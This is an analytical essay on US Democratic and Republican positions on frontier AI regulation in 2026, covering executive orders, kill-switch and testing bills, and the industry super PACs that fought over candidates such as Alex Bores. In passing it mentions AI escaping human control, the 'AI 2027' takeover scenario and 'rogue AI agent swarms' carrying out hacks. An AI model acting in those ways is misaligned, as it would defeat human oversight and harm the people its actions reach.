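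More is public about Public First, the network Brad Carson leads, because Anthropic has acknowledged donating to it. The Financial Times' *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms* reports that Anthropic confirmed its donation could not be used to influence elections directly. Democrats who distrust the industry may still wonder why a frontier developer is helping fund the campaign to regulate it.

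Some strategists want the party to commit quickly. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, told Otterbein and Thompson that it was "a big strategic error" for Democrats not to own the issue. He worried that Vice President JD Vance might come out for a data centre moratorium first. At the November conference in Denver where Tomorrow Together announced its project, the Democratic data analyst David Shor called AI a rare issue on which voters of both parties embrace regulation. That agreement could help pass a law, but it could also make the issue harder for Democrats to own, since Republicans could copy their position as they did on data centres.

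### Why party leaders have not settled on a position

The party's left most often attributes the divide to donors. Heer (2025) argued in *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight* that Democratic leaders were following the industry's money instead of their voters. The following month, advocacy groups complained to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, that the leaders of his new AI policy commission had deep ties to Big Tech. The commission's co-chairs included Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026).

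Fear of the industry's spending may influence Democrats as much as hope of receiving it. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes a prediction that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing". Ocasio-Cortez has pledged to refuse money from AI interests and urged other candidates to do the same. Unlike a post calling for legislation, the pledge requires her to give up potential donations, though a politician with many small donors can afford this more easily than a new candidate.

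Democrats became more critical of AI during a year of heavy industry spending, so money can't explain everything. They also lacked a policy that the whole party could support. In August, *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (Axios, 2026) described one-off proposals, mostly from the left, that had failed to win over the wider caucus. A month later, *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) found that the party had done little to turn anxiety about AI into a recognisable platform, except partly on data centres.

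Unions could push Democrats to make AI a signature issue, but their members' interests conflict. Construction unions often support data centres because the projects employ their members. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, have campaigned for laws that would keep a human in self-driving trucks, and California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed such bills in 2023 and 2024. Neither position depends on whether advanced AI could escape human control. If union leaders came to see frontier AI as a threat to most of their members' jobs, Democrats might shift their position as they once did on trade, though they would probably pursue worker protections before safety tests.

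Many Democrats also distrust the most prominent people warning about AI. Cappelletti notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for more government oversight. A skeptic might think they are exaggerating their products' power, or want rules that only large companies can afford to follow. After a trip to Silicon Valley, Murphy wrote that "any talk about ethical or moral AI is just whitewash". Yet he took Coxon's warning seriously, describing AI companies as "in a blind race to build a death machine first". Democrats like Murphy may find a warning more believable from someone who quit an AI company than from someone who runs one.

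Finally, Democrats disagree about how real the danger is. Buttigieg said in September that "of course" AI poses a threat to humanity. Lofgren opposed SB 1047 in 2024, complaining that it focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected existing harms such as misinformation and discrimination. She now hopes to chair the House Science Committee, where she would have a say over bills like Trahan's. She told Reuters that Democrats would pursue "responsible regulations" while "fostering innovation". Almost any Democrat could accept that position, and it doesn't show whether she has changed her mind about catastrophic risk.

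## Republicans who want AI safety rules and the president who resists them

Republicans are as divided over AI as Democrats, but most of them defer to President Trump, who calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". Several Republicans in Congress want the government to test frontier models or to be able to shut them down, and Republican officials in Florida and Utah have tried to regulate AI companies. Trump can't run again in 2028, so the party's position could change with its next nominee.

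### What the Republican camps want

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri leads the populists. His bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In September 2026 the two senators wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote, citing recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" and arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) published the letter.

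Hawley told a reporter that the bill was "pretty modest" (Raw Story, *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026). It is modest compared with Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, because Hawley's programme is mainly meant to gather evidence for later oversight. But the bill addresses AI risk much more directly than most of what either party campaigned on in 2026.

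Hawley's wider argument is about the power of a few very rich companies, which he thinks are building machines to replace American workers and form attachments with American children. He has a separate bill to keep children away from chatbots. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, went further in October 2025, when he signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. Nicastro (2026) reports in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* that Bannon and Sanders headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington the following September.

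Many religious conservatives share this suspicion for a different reason. They believe human beings have a dignity no machine can have, and some AI developers talk openly about surpassing or merging with humanity. Pope Leo XIV has also warned Silicon Valley about AI. The belief in human dignity could support strict limits on superintelligence, but religious groups' demands have mostly concerned children, pornography and companion chatbots.

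Other Republicans mainly object to the federal government stopping states from passing their own AI laws. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called taking that power from states "a subsidy to Big Tech" in November 2025. He argued that states needed that power to protect children, creators' work and communities near data centres. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The same day, Byron Donalds, Trump's preferred candidate to succeed DeSantis, broke with the president over who should regulate AI, according to Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026).

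State laws are currently the only binding American rules on AI risk, so these Republicans are useful allies for people worried about it. But DeSantis's reasons don't depend on AI being able to cause a catastrophe.

Security-minded Republicans think the United States needs AI safeguards to win the race with China. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas representative, sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act with the Democrat Ted Lieu. The bill would require powerful frontier models to have a shutdown mechanism and let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to use it. Moran has kept the industry's support despite his views. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a super PAC that opposes most AI regulation spent $200,000 to back him.

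In June, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana asked the administration to consider, when it tests new models, the danger of AI that improves itself without human help, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). A year earlier, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a House committee that he wanted America to beat China commercially and militarily, but that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" (Beall, 2025). He was open to a narrow deal with Beijing if each side could verify the other's compliance.

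### The case for moving faster

Trump, his former AI adviser David Sacks, Vice President JD Vance and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas are accelerationists, meaning they want AI to develop as fast as possible with few new rules. The only written commitment Republicans have made on AI regulation is their 2024 platform's promise to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump did on his first day back in office.

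Their main argument is about China. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, argued in a 2025 paper that the country leading in AI would shape the world order, and that America had to choose between "entrepreneurial freedom" and European "command-and-control". Bull Moose Project's *In Support of Sen. Ted Cruz’s AI Framework* approvingly quotes Cruz's argument that if America falls behind, authoritarian governments will decide which values AI reflects. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio called the AI competition a "binary race" at an event described in WCBM's *At Townhall Live, Lawmakers Say Trump’s Federal AI Framework Is Critical*.

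Competition with China is a strong argument against a unilateral pause, which could give China time to catch up, but a weaker one against testing, because a few weeks of tests would reduce America's lead only slightly. House Speaker Mike Johnson conflated the two in September when he told reporters that companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge, although neither Hawley's bill nor Moran's would impose a moratorium.

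Republicans also disagree about what beating China on AI would involve. Leicht points out in *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* that economic and security goals conflict over the export of advanced chips. Selling chips widely earns money and spreads American technology, while restricting them keeps the most capable AI under American control. Someone who wants to beat China could support either policy.

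A second argument is that heavy regulation protects large companies from small competitors. A market leader such as OpenAI may gain from expensive rules because it can afford a hundred compliance lawyers and a start-up can't. Stokel-Walker reports that Vance worries about leading companies "closing the drawbridge" in this way. In October 2025, Sacks went further and accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to get rules that suited it.

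Regulation has protected established companies in other industries, but this argument applies to some AI rules more than others. California's SB 53 applies its main duties only to the largest frontier developers, so it puts little burden on a small company that builds an app on someone else's model. Vance's concern would be more serious if Congress required a licence for every AI product.

The accelerationists also think existing law is enough. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Trump wrote in September. Prosecutors can charge people who use AI to commit crimes, but prosecutions, like lawsuits, mostly come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

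### The fight over state laws

The conflict between these camps became public in the summer of 2025, over the House's ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Cruz championed it in the Senate and tried to save it by tying it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians, negotiated a shorter version with him and then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

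Republicans were less united than that vote suggests. Once Cruz had clearly lost, he and other senators who liked the idea of a moratorium voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

Its supporters soon tried again. In September 2025 Representative Darrell Issa of California held a hearing on the "Californication" of AI rules and complained of a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" (Bloomberg Government's *‘Californication’ of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025)). In November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language that they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025)). By early December they had given up on that as well, according to Beecher Local's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium* (2025).

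Trump then acted without Congress. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes his December 2025 executive order, which set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so government lawyers have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and hardly any federal statutes cover frontier AI. The order probably had more effect as a warning to state legislators than in court.

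The White House gave Utah a more direct warning in February 2026. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, had proposed requiring frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and protecting children. His bill resembled SB 53 and would have cost the companies little. The White House sent the state's Republican senators a memo that opposed the bill outright and called it unfixable, and the bill stalled. Trump's advisers had often described state regulation as something California Democrats were imposing on the country, but this was a mild disclosure bill from their own party.

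In March the White House published a framework for the national law it wanted instead. The summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists the framework's topics as children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce, but not catastrophic risk. The framework did not unite Republicans. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) describes Hawley and Representative Kat Cammack of Florida taking different views of AI at the same event that week.

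The most serious attempt at a compromise is Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. It would set national transparency rules that cover catastrophic risk and, in return, block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An AI safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

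A national rule would cover companies in every state, including those with no AI law. But if it replaced stronger laws in California, New York and Illinois, it would remove the strictest protections that exist. DeSantis has attacked the White House over possible federal limits on state laws (Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*), so Republican leaders can't count on their own party to accept a deal that replaces state laws with a national rule.

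### From voluntary testing to the Super Intelligence Force

While fighting state laws, the administration began to take some dangers of frontier AI more seriously. It drafted an order asking companies to give the government early access to their most advanced models, and Trump was due to sign it in front of technology executives on 21 May 2026. He cancelled the event, saying "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026).

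On 2 June, Trump signed an AI executive order that was weaker than an earlier draft. The government would request access to new models 30 days before release instead of 90. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the change followed industry complaints. Agencies would also develop tests of AI's hacking abilities and set up a clearinghouse for information on software vulnerabilities, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

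Companies can refuse to take part in the review. The Washington Times (2026) notes that the order explicitly rules out reading the review as a licensing requirement. The order also defines the models it covers by their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a model unusually good at designing viruses but not at hacking might not be covered. The opening section of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), credits American leadership in AI partly to the refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Still, Trump had accepted that the government should examine some models before their public release.

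Three months later, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down and for governments to regulate it. Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Trump responded on 14 September in a series of posts, calling the danger a hoax, comparing it to his two impeachments, and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

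Vance gave a calmer answer the same day. He felt "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them", which seemed to him "a bit of a trojan horse" (Rupar, 2026). *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (IANS, 2026) reports that he still wanted Congress and the White House to agree on some rules that dealt with AI's risks and kept America ahead of China. He also told Americans that they "should not be scared" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026).

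Vance was right to ask about the companies' motives, but besides the executives, about 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies backed a slowdown, according to Nicastro. Most of those employees would be risking the value of their own shares.

Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI on 22 September (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). A week later, the White House made its preference for cooperation official by releasing an accord with the industry, and Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

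On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments* adds that it would coordinate between the government, companies, consumers and religious groups. The mention of religious groups suggests that Trump had noticed unease about AI among his religious supporters.

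At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on AI's risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", according to Hashim and Irwin. It also asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to set up ways to report incidents. Within about a month of Trump's "hoax" posts, his task force was studying whether people could lose control of AI. If the report finds a serious danger, Republicans who want rules could cite it without appearing to side with Democrats. But the Force answers to the president, who can ignore the report or never publish it.

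### Why most Republicans follow the president

Some Republicans already openly disagree with Trump. In mid-September, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). But Roll Call found that Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that week, and John Barrasso, the Senate Republican whip, did not expect any proposal to reach a vote.

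Members have reason to fear a primary. In 2022 Liz Cheney of Wyoming, who had voted to impeach Trump, lost hers by 37 points to a challenger he endorsed. In June 2025 Trump threatened to find a challenger to Tillis for opposing his budget bill, and Tillis announced the next day that he would not run again. Trump doesn't have to make such threats often, since most members will avoid a fight they expect to lose.

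The timing of the September dissent fits this explanation. By then nearly every state had held its primaries, so a Republican House member who contradicted the president would not face primary voters again until 2028. Hawley's seat is not up until 2030, and Tillis, who also rejected the word "hoax", was retiring. Tillis was free to disagree with Trump about the danger, but he still did not support strict rules. He wanted the industry to begin by regulating itself, and he had been the only senator to vote for the moratorium.

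Trump can punish members in primaries because so many Republican voters trust him, and many of them also take their policy opinions from him. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested his influence on voters' opinions in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Trump was a good subject because he had at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. In January 2017 they asked about 1,300 people about ten policies, including the minimum wage, taxes and immigration. They told one randomly assigned group that Trump supported the liberal position, told another that he supported the conservative one, and did not mention him to a third.

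Republicans who heard that Trump took the liberal position were on average roughly 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to take it too. The effect was greatest among strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew less about politics. Self-described conservatives were also especially likely to follow him, even when he moved to the left.

Survey experiments measure people's answers seconds after they hear a cue, which they may forget by the next day. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used repeated interviews with the same people in real campaigns to see whether voters changed candidates to match their opinions or changed their opinions to match their candidate. In 2000, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. As people learned where the candidates stood, they tended to adopt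 the view of the one they already preferred, and few switched to the candidate who agreed with them.

Voters are probably especially open to such cues on AI, because most have not thought about it for long and neither party has a settled reputation on it. In Navigator's polls, AI became more popular among Republicans after Trump's summit with technology executives, which is consistent with this. But the effect of such cues seems limited, since most Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast two weeks after Trump's "hoax" posts.

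Lenz also found that although voters often copy a politician's policies, they judge his performance for themselves, particularly on the economy. If an AI system caused a visible disaster, Trump would find it much harder to persuade Republicans that nothing had gone wrong than to persuade them that licensing is a bad idea.

The president's hold on his party matters even after the midterms, because he can still veto bills. If every Democrat supported an AI safety law, overriding a veto would take about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The dozen or so who told MS NOW that AI is risky are too few, and even they might not vote to override a president of their own party.

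### Could another nominee change the party's position?

The same mechanism could work in the other direction. Trump himself changed his party's position on trade. Republicans had long favoured free-trade agreements more than most Democrats did, but their support fell sharply while he campaigned against the agreements in 2015 and 2016. If a nominee who warned about AI had the effect that Barber and Pope measured, the share of Republicans who think AI is moving too fast would rise from the 54 percent that AP-NORC found in September to between 64 and 69 percent, about the same as in May 2026. This very rough calculation suggests that a new leader could reverse the decline in concern that Trump seems to have caused.

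A candidate would first have to win the nomination, however, and many primary voters will still be listening to Trump. Candidates who attack AI companies also risk having the industry spend money against them. In July 2026, Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety, announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The project could reduce that risk a little.

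JD Vance is the hardest candidate to predict. His official position has changed little since February 2025, when he told European leaders in Paris not to over-regulate AI. Stokel-Walker summarises the priorities he gave there as American leadership, light regulation, AI free of ideological censorship and benefits for workers. Vance also said that AI "will never replace human beings".

In a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and may escape human control. When Douthat asked whether the United States should pause if that began to happen, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. A verifiable agreement with China would address that objection.

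His dislike of large technology companies could also lead him to support rules that apply only to them. He could present these as a way to stop Silicon Valley from gathering too much power, which would fit the "Trojan horse" remark. But as vice president he has defended the administration's record in public, and Democrats would remind voters of that. He would probably need an incident, or for Trump to change his mind, to explain his new position.

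Marco Rubio, who became secretary of state in 2025, has made AI much less central to his politics. As a senator he was a leading critic of China and wanted to limit its access to American technology, so strict controls on chip exports would be a natural policy for him. He could argue on the same grounds for better security at AI companies, to stop China from stealing their models. It is much less clear whether he would support tests for loss of control, and he could not easily criticise Trump's approach while serving in his cabinet.

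DeSantis has the strongest record of opposing the White House on AI. In December 2025 he proposed an AI "bill of rights" for Florida that would protect children who use chatbots and limit data centres. He has also rejected the idea that machines might supplant people, arguing that God gave rights to humans, not computers. A campaign on those themes could appeal to populists, religious conservatives and Republicans who dislike federal control.

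A DeSantis campaign would not necessarily be about AI risk. Florida's proposals concerned chatbots, privacy and electricity bills much more than loss of control, so he would have to add something like Hawley's testing programme or Moran's kill switch. When he ran against Trump in 2024, he finished about 30 points behind him in Iowa, the first state to vote, and dropped out within a week.

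## Industry money and candidates who campaign on regulation

A candidate who wants strict rules for AI companies has to consider how much the industry might spend against them. In the 2026 elections, a group of AI investors and executives spent about $8 million to keep Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety law, out of Congress. Bores lost his primary, but the winner also promised to regulate AI, and by October some of the group's donors had backed away from it.

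### How a fund can deter candidates

A fund that wants to prevent regulation doesn't have to attack everyone who supports it. It can work in four steps:

1. The fund announces how much money it has and what it wants.
2. It picks one candidate who disagrees and spends heavily against them.
3. It takes credit when that candidate loses.
4. Other candidates drop the subject or soften their position before the fund has spent anything on them.

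The fourth step makes the plan cheap. Spending $10 million to change who holds one of the 535 seats in Congress is poor value on its own, but excellent value if dozens of other members then vote differently. Unspent money can also deter people, so a fund that finishes an election with a lot left over has not necessarily failed.

A candidate can treat the decision as a comparison. Speaking out makes sense if:

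votes gained > chance of an attack × votes lost to the attack

Suppose, with invented figures, that calling for strict AI rules gains a primary candidate 500 votes, but an attack by the industry would lose her 3,000. Speaking out then gains her votes on average only if the chance of an attack is below 1 in 6. If she thinks the chance is 1 in 10, she expects to lose 300 votes, so she speaks out. If the industry's fund then defeats someone in another state and she raises her estimate to 1 in 4, she expects to lose 750 votes and drops the subject.

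If a group that supports regulation would spend enough to win back 1,500 of the 3,000 votes, an attack would lose her only 1,500. At a 1 in 4 chance of an attack, her expected loss is 375 votes, so she speaks out again. The group doesn't have to spend anything on her either, as long as she believes it would.

Politicians care more about winning than about their average number of votes, though. A candidate who expects to win by 2,000 votes has little use for another 500, but she would lose the election if she lost 3,000. Someone who is 10,000 votes behind has almost nothing to lose and could use the publicity. So a fund like this should frighten incumbents and front-runners more than outsiders.

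### Fairshake and the crypto model

The AI industry took this approach from cryptocurrency companies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the crypto super PAC Fairshake raised a huge sum, punished candidates who favoured regulation and supported potential allies in both parties. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that AI donors have followed the same model closely.

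In early 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million on ads against Katie Porter, a California Democrat running for the Senate. Porter had not made crypto a major part of her politics, although she was close to Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of its leading critics. The ads attacked Porter over her campaign donors and did not mention crypto. She came third in a primary from which only two candidates advanced.

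Porter might well have lost anyway, since Adam Schiff had much more money and led the polls. But deterrence depended more on what other politicians concluded. In *Silicon Valley, the New Lobbying Monster* (2024), a political operative told the journalist Charles Duhigg that attacking Porter let the industry warn others that even mild criticism could end a career.

Later that year Fairshake spent about $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump won by eleven, so the presidential race may explain his defeat. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) quotes Fairshake's boast that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

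Congress then gave the industry much of what it wanted. In 2025 it passed a law on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money, and 18 Democratic senators voted for it. Fear of Fairshake may explain those votes, but 71 House Democrats had already voted for a broader crypto bill in May 2024, six months before Brown's defeat, so some of them probably agreed with the industry or had constituents who did.

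The threat of industry spending became much weaker in 2026. Crypto groups spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. They opposed him even though he had softened his tone on crypto when he began his comeback. Politicians have less reason to make concessions if the industry will attack them anyway.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Fortune (2025) reports that it planned to support friendly Democrats and Republicans in state and federal elections and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Fairshake's success had emboldened the group.

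Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, gave $25 million each to a network of AI super PACs, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million, separate from the $25 million that went to the pro-Trump MAGA Inc. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) lists smaller donors, including Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. The network supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

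Leading the Future shares some people with Fairshake. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the industry, points out that Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, worked on Fairshake with Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's chief political strategist. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Lehane was among those who advised on setting up the new group.

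Vlasto denies that the group opposes all regulation. He told CNBC that it wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" and does not oppose state laws as such. Future Caucus, an organisation for young legislators, reported that he and his co-leader presented their cause at the launch as one of economic growth, national security and global leadership.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, started Public First a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It too has an arm for each party. CNBC reports it had raised $80 million by the end of June. Carson said some of this came from employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies, but most donors are secret because the money goes through a nonprofit, Public First Action.

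Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The nonprofit is barred from using this donation to influence elections, but with $20 million for public education, it can put more of its other money into campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave Public First $1 million of his own money, Sledge reports.

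Both networks want to protect children online, and Carson would accept preemption of state laws in exchange for a "comprehensive federal approach". The networks disagree mostly about how strict a federal standard would have to be before Congress blocked state laws.

### The race in New York's 12th District

In November 2025, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target (Bellan 2025, *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*). He was running in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. The group says it supports the RAISE Act, Bores's AI safety law, in the weakened form New York's governor signed. CNBC reports that the group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version.

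According to Stan, Leading the Future spent just over $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. In June, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39 percent of the vote. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher was already the favourite and that former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him.

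Leading the Future defeated its target but gained very little in policy, because the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and by October he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. A politician watching this race would have learned that a candidate can support AI safety laws and still win if the industry spends its money attacking someone else.

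Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, argues the attack helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and ended up within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Bores gained a lot of support, but he also had about $15 million of friendly advertising, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent. The race can't show how much of his rise came from backlash and how much from Public First. Most candidates who are attacked will also get less attention than Bores, who was the first and ran in a city full of national journalists.

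Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, thinks the spending was partly a message to other politicians. He says Leading the Future wanted to warn them that it would go after anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted to assure them that they could count on its help. This is close to the calculation above, since one side was trying to increase the political harm a politician could expect from speaking out and the other was trying to reduce it. Kovacevich thought neither had clearly succeeded.

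The ads also fit his view, since they often didn't mention AI. Voters who saw those ads would not have learned that AI policy was at stake, but politicians know who paid for them.

### The retreat to safe seats

After New York, the AI groups mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly on seats where its candidate was almost certain to win.

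Spending on safe seats can be useful because whoever wins the primary may stay in Congress for decades. Fox News reports that Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million for candidates in three safe-seat Republican primaries, in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. A small sum in a quiet primary may also earn more gratitude than a large one in a Senate race. But supporting allies who would probably win anyway does little to frighten opponents.

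Backing likely winners also produces a flattering record. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting for theirs. Public First did almost as well, with Bores its only loss in 11 races. White calls this strategy "back the winners" when crypto groups use it. Candidates supported by the crypto group Fairshake won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

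Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election. Two linked super PACs supported the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. White published the morning after the election, so late filings may explain the difference.

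Like Brown's victory, the result is only weak evidence about the money's effect, because Democrats won almost all the close races. In the closest ones, most Republicans with support from either AI network lost. Public First, for example, spent $960,000 supporting Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary, and he then lost the general election to the Democratic incumbent.

### Donors and employees turn against the plan

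Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half of it in 2026. The Brockmans did not give the second $25 million. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June that he had no plans to give more. Brockman wrote that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here".

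OpenAI's employees had objected for months, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the decision to their pressure. On 1 June the company said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no outside political group spoke for it. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter safety rules for frontier AI companies.

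In October a spokesman for Conway, a major Democratic donor, said that Conway regretted giving to Leading the Future, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hashim and Irwin report that the group received no new donations between July and September. They think the group alienated Democratic donors with partisan moves, as Fairshake had, and that its leaders underestimated how angry OpenAI's employees would be.

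The simple model of deterrence doesn't account for the employees' revolt. Some AI researchers think their employer's product might kill everyone, which a crypto exchange's staff are unlikely to think about theirs. AI companies compete fiercely to hire AI researchers, so an executive who pays for attacks on safety advocates may lose people the company needs. This makes the threat harder to sustain than it was for crypto.

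Meanwhile, more safety groups began spending on elections. By mid-October Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported. In North Carolina it opposed Laurie Buckhout, a Republican who had received $509,000 in support from Leading the Future in her primary, and she lost. In Colorado, You Can Push Back spent $977,000 supporting Manny Rutinel in his Democratic primary, and Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, whom Rutinel beat in November. In October, Public First gave a further $3 million to a super PAC supporting the San Francisco congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety bills.

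### How much the AI groups raised and spent

Published totals for AI money in the midterms range from about $50 million to $250 million, mainly because they count different things. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports the network's claim that it had raised more than $140 million.

| What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraising by both main AI networks up to mid-2026, by their own account | Over $200 million | CNBC |
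| Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated groups | Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
| Leading the Future network's fundraising up to April 2026, by its own account | Over $140 million | Axios |
| Leading the Future's fundraising up to June 2026 | Over $75 million | Michigan Public |
| Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together, whole election | $250 million | White |
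| Spending by crypto super PACs, whole election | $170 million | White |
| Spending by AI super PACs on House and Senate seats, whole election | $79 million | Stan |
| Spending by the two main AI networks in primaries | $50.7 million | Sledge |

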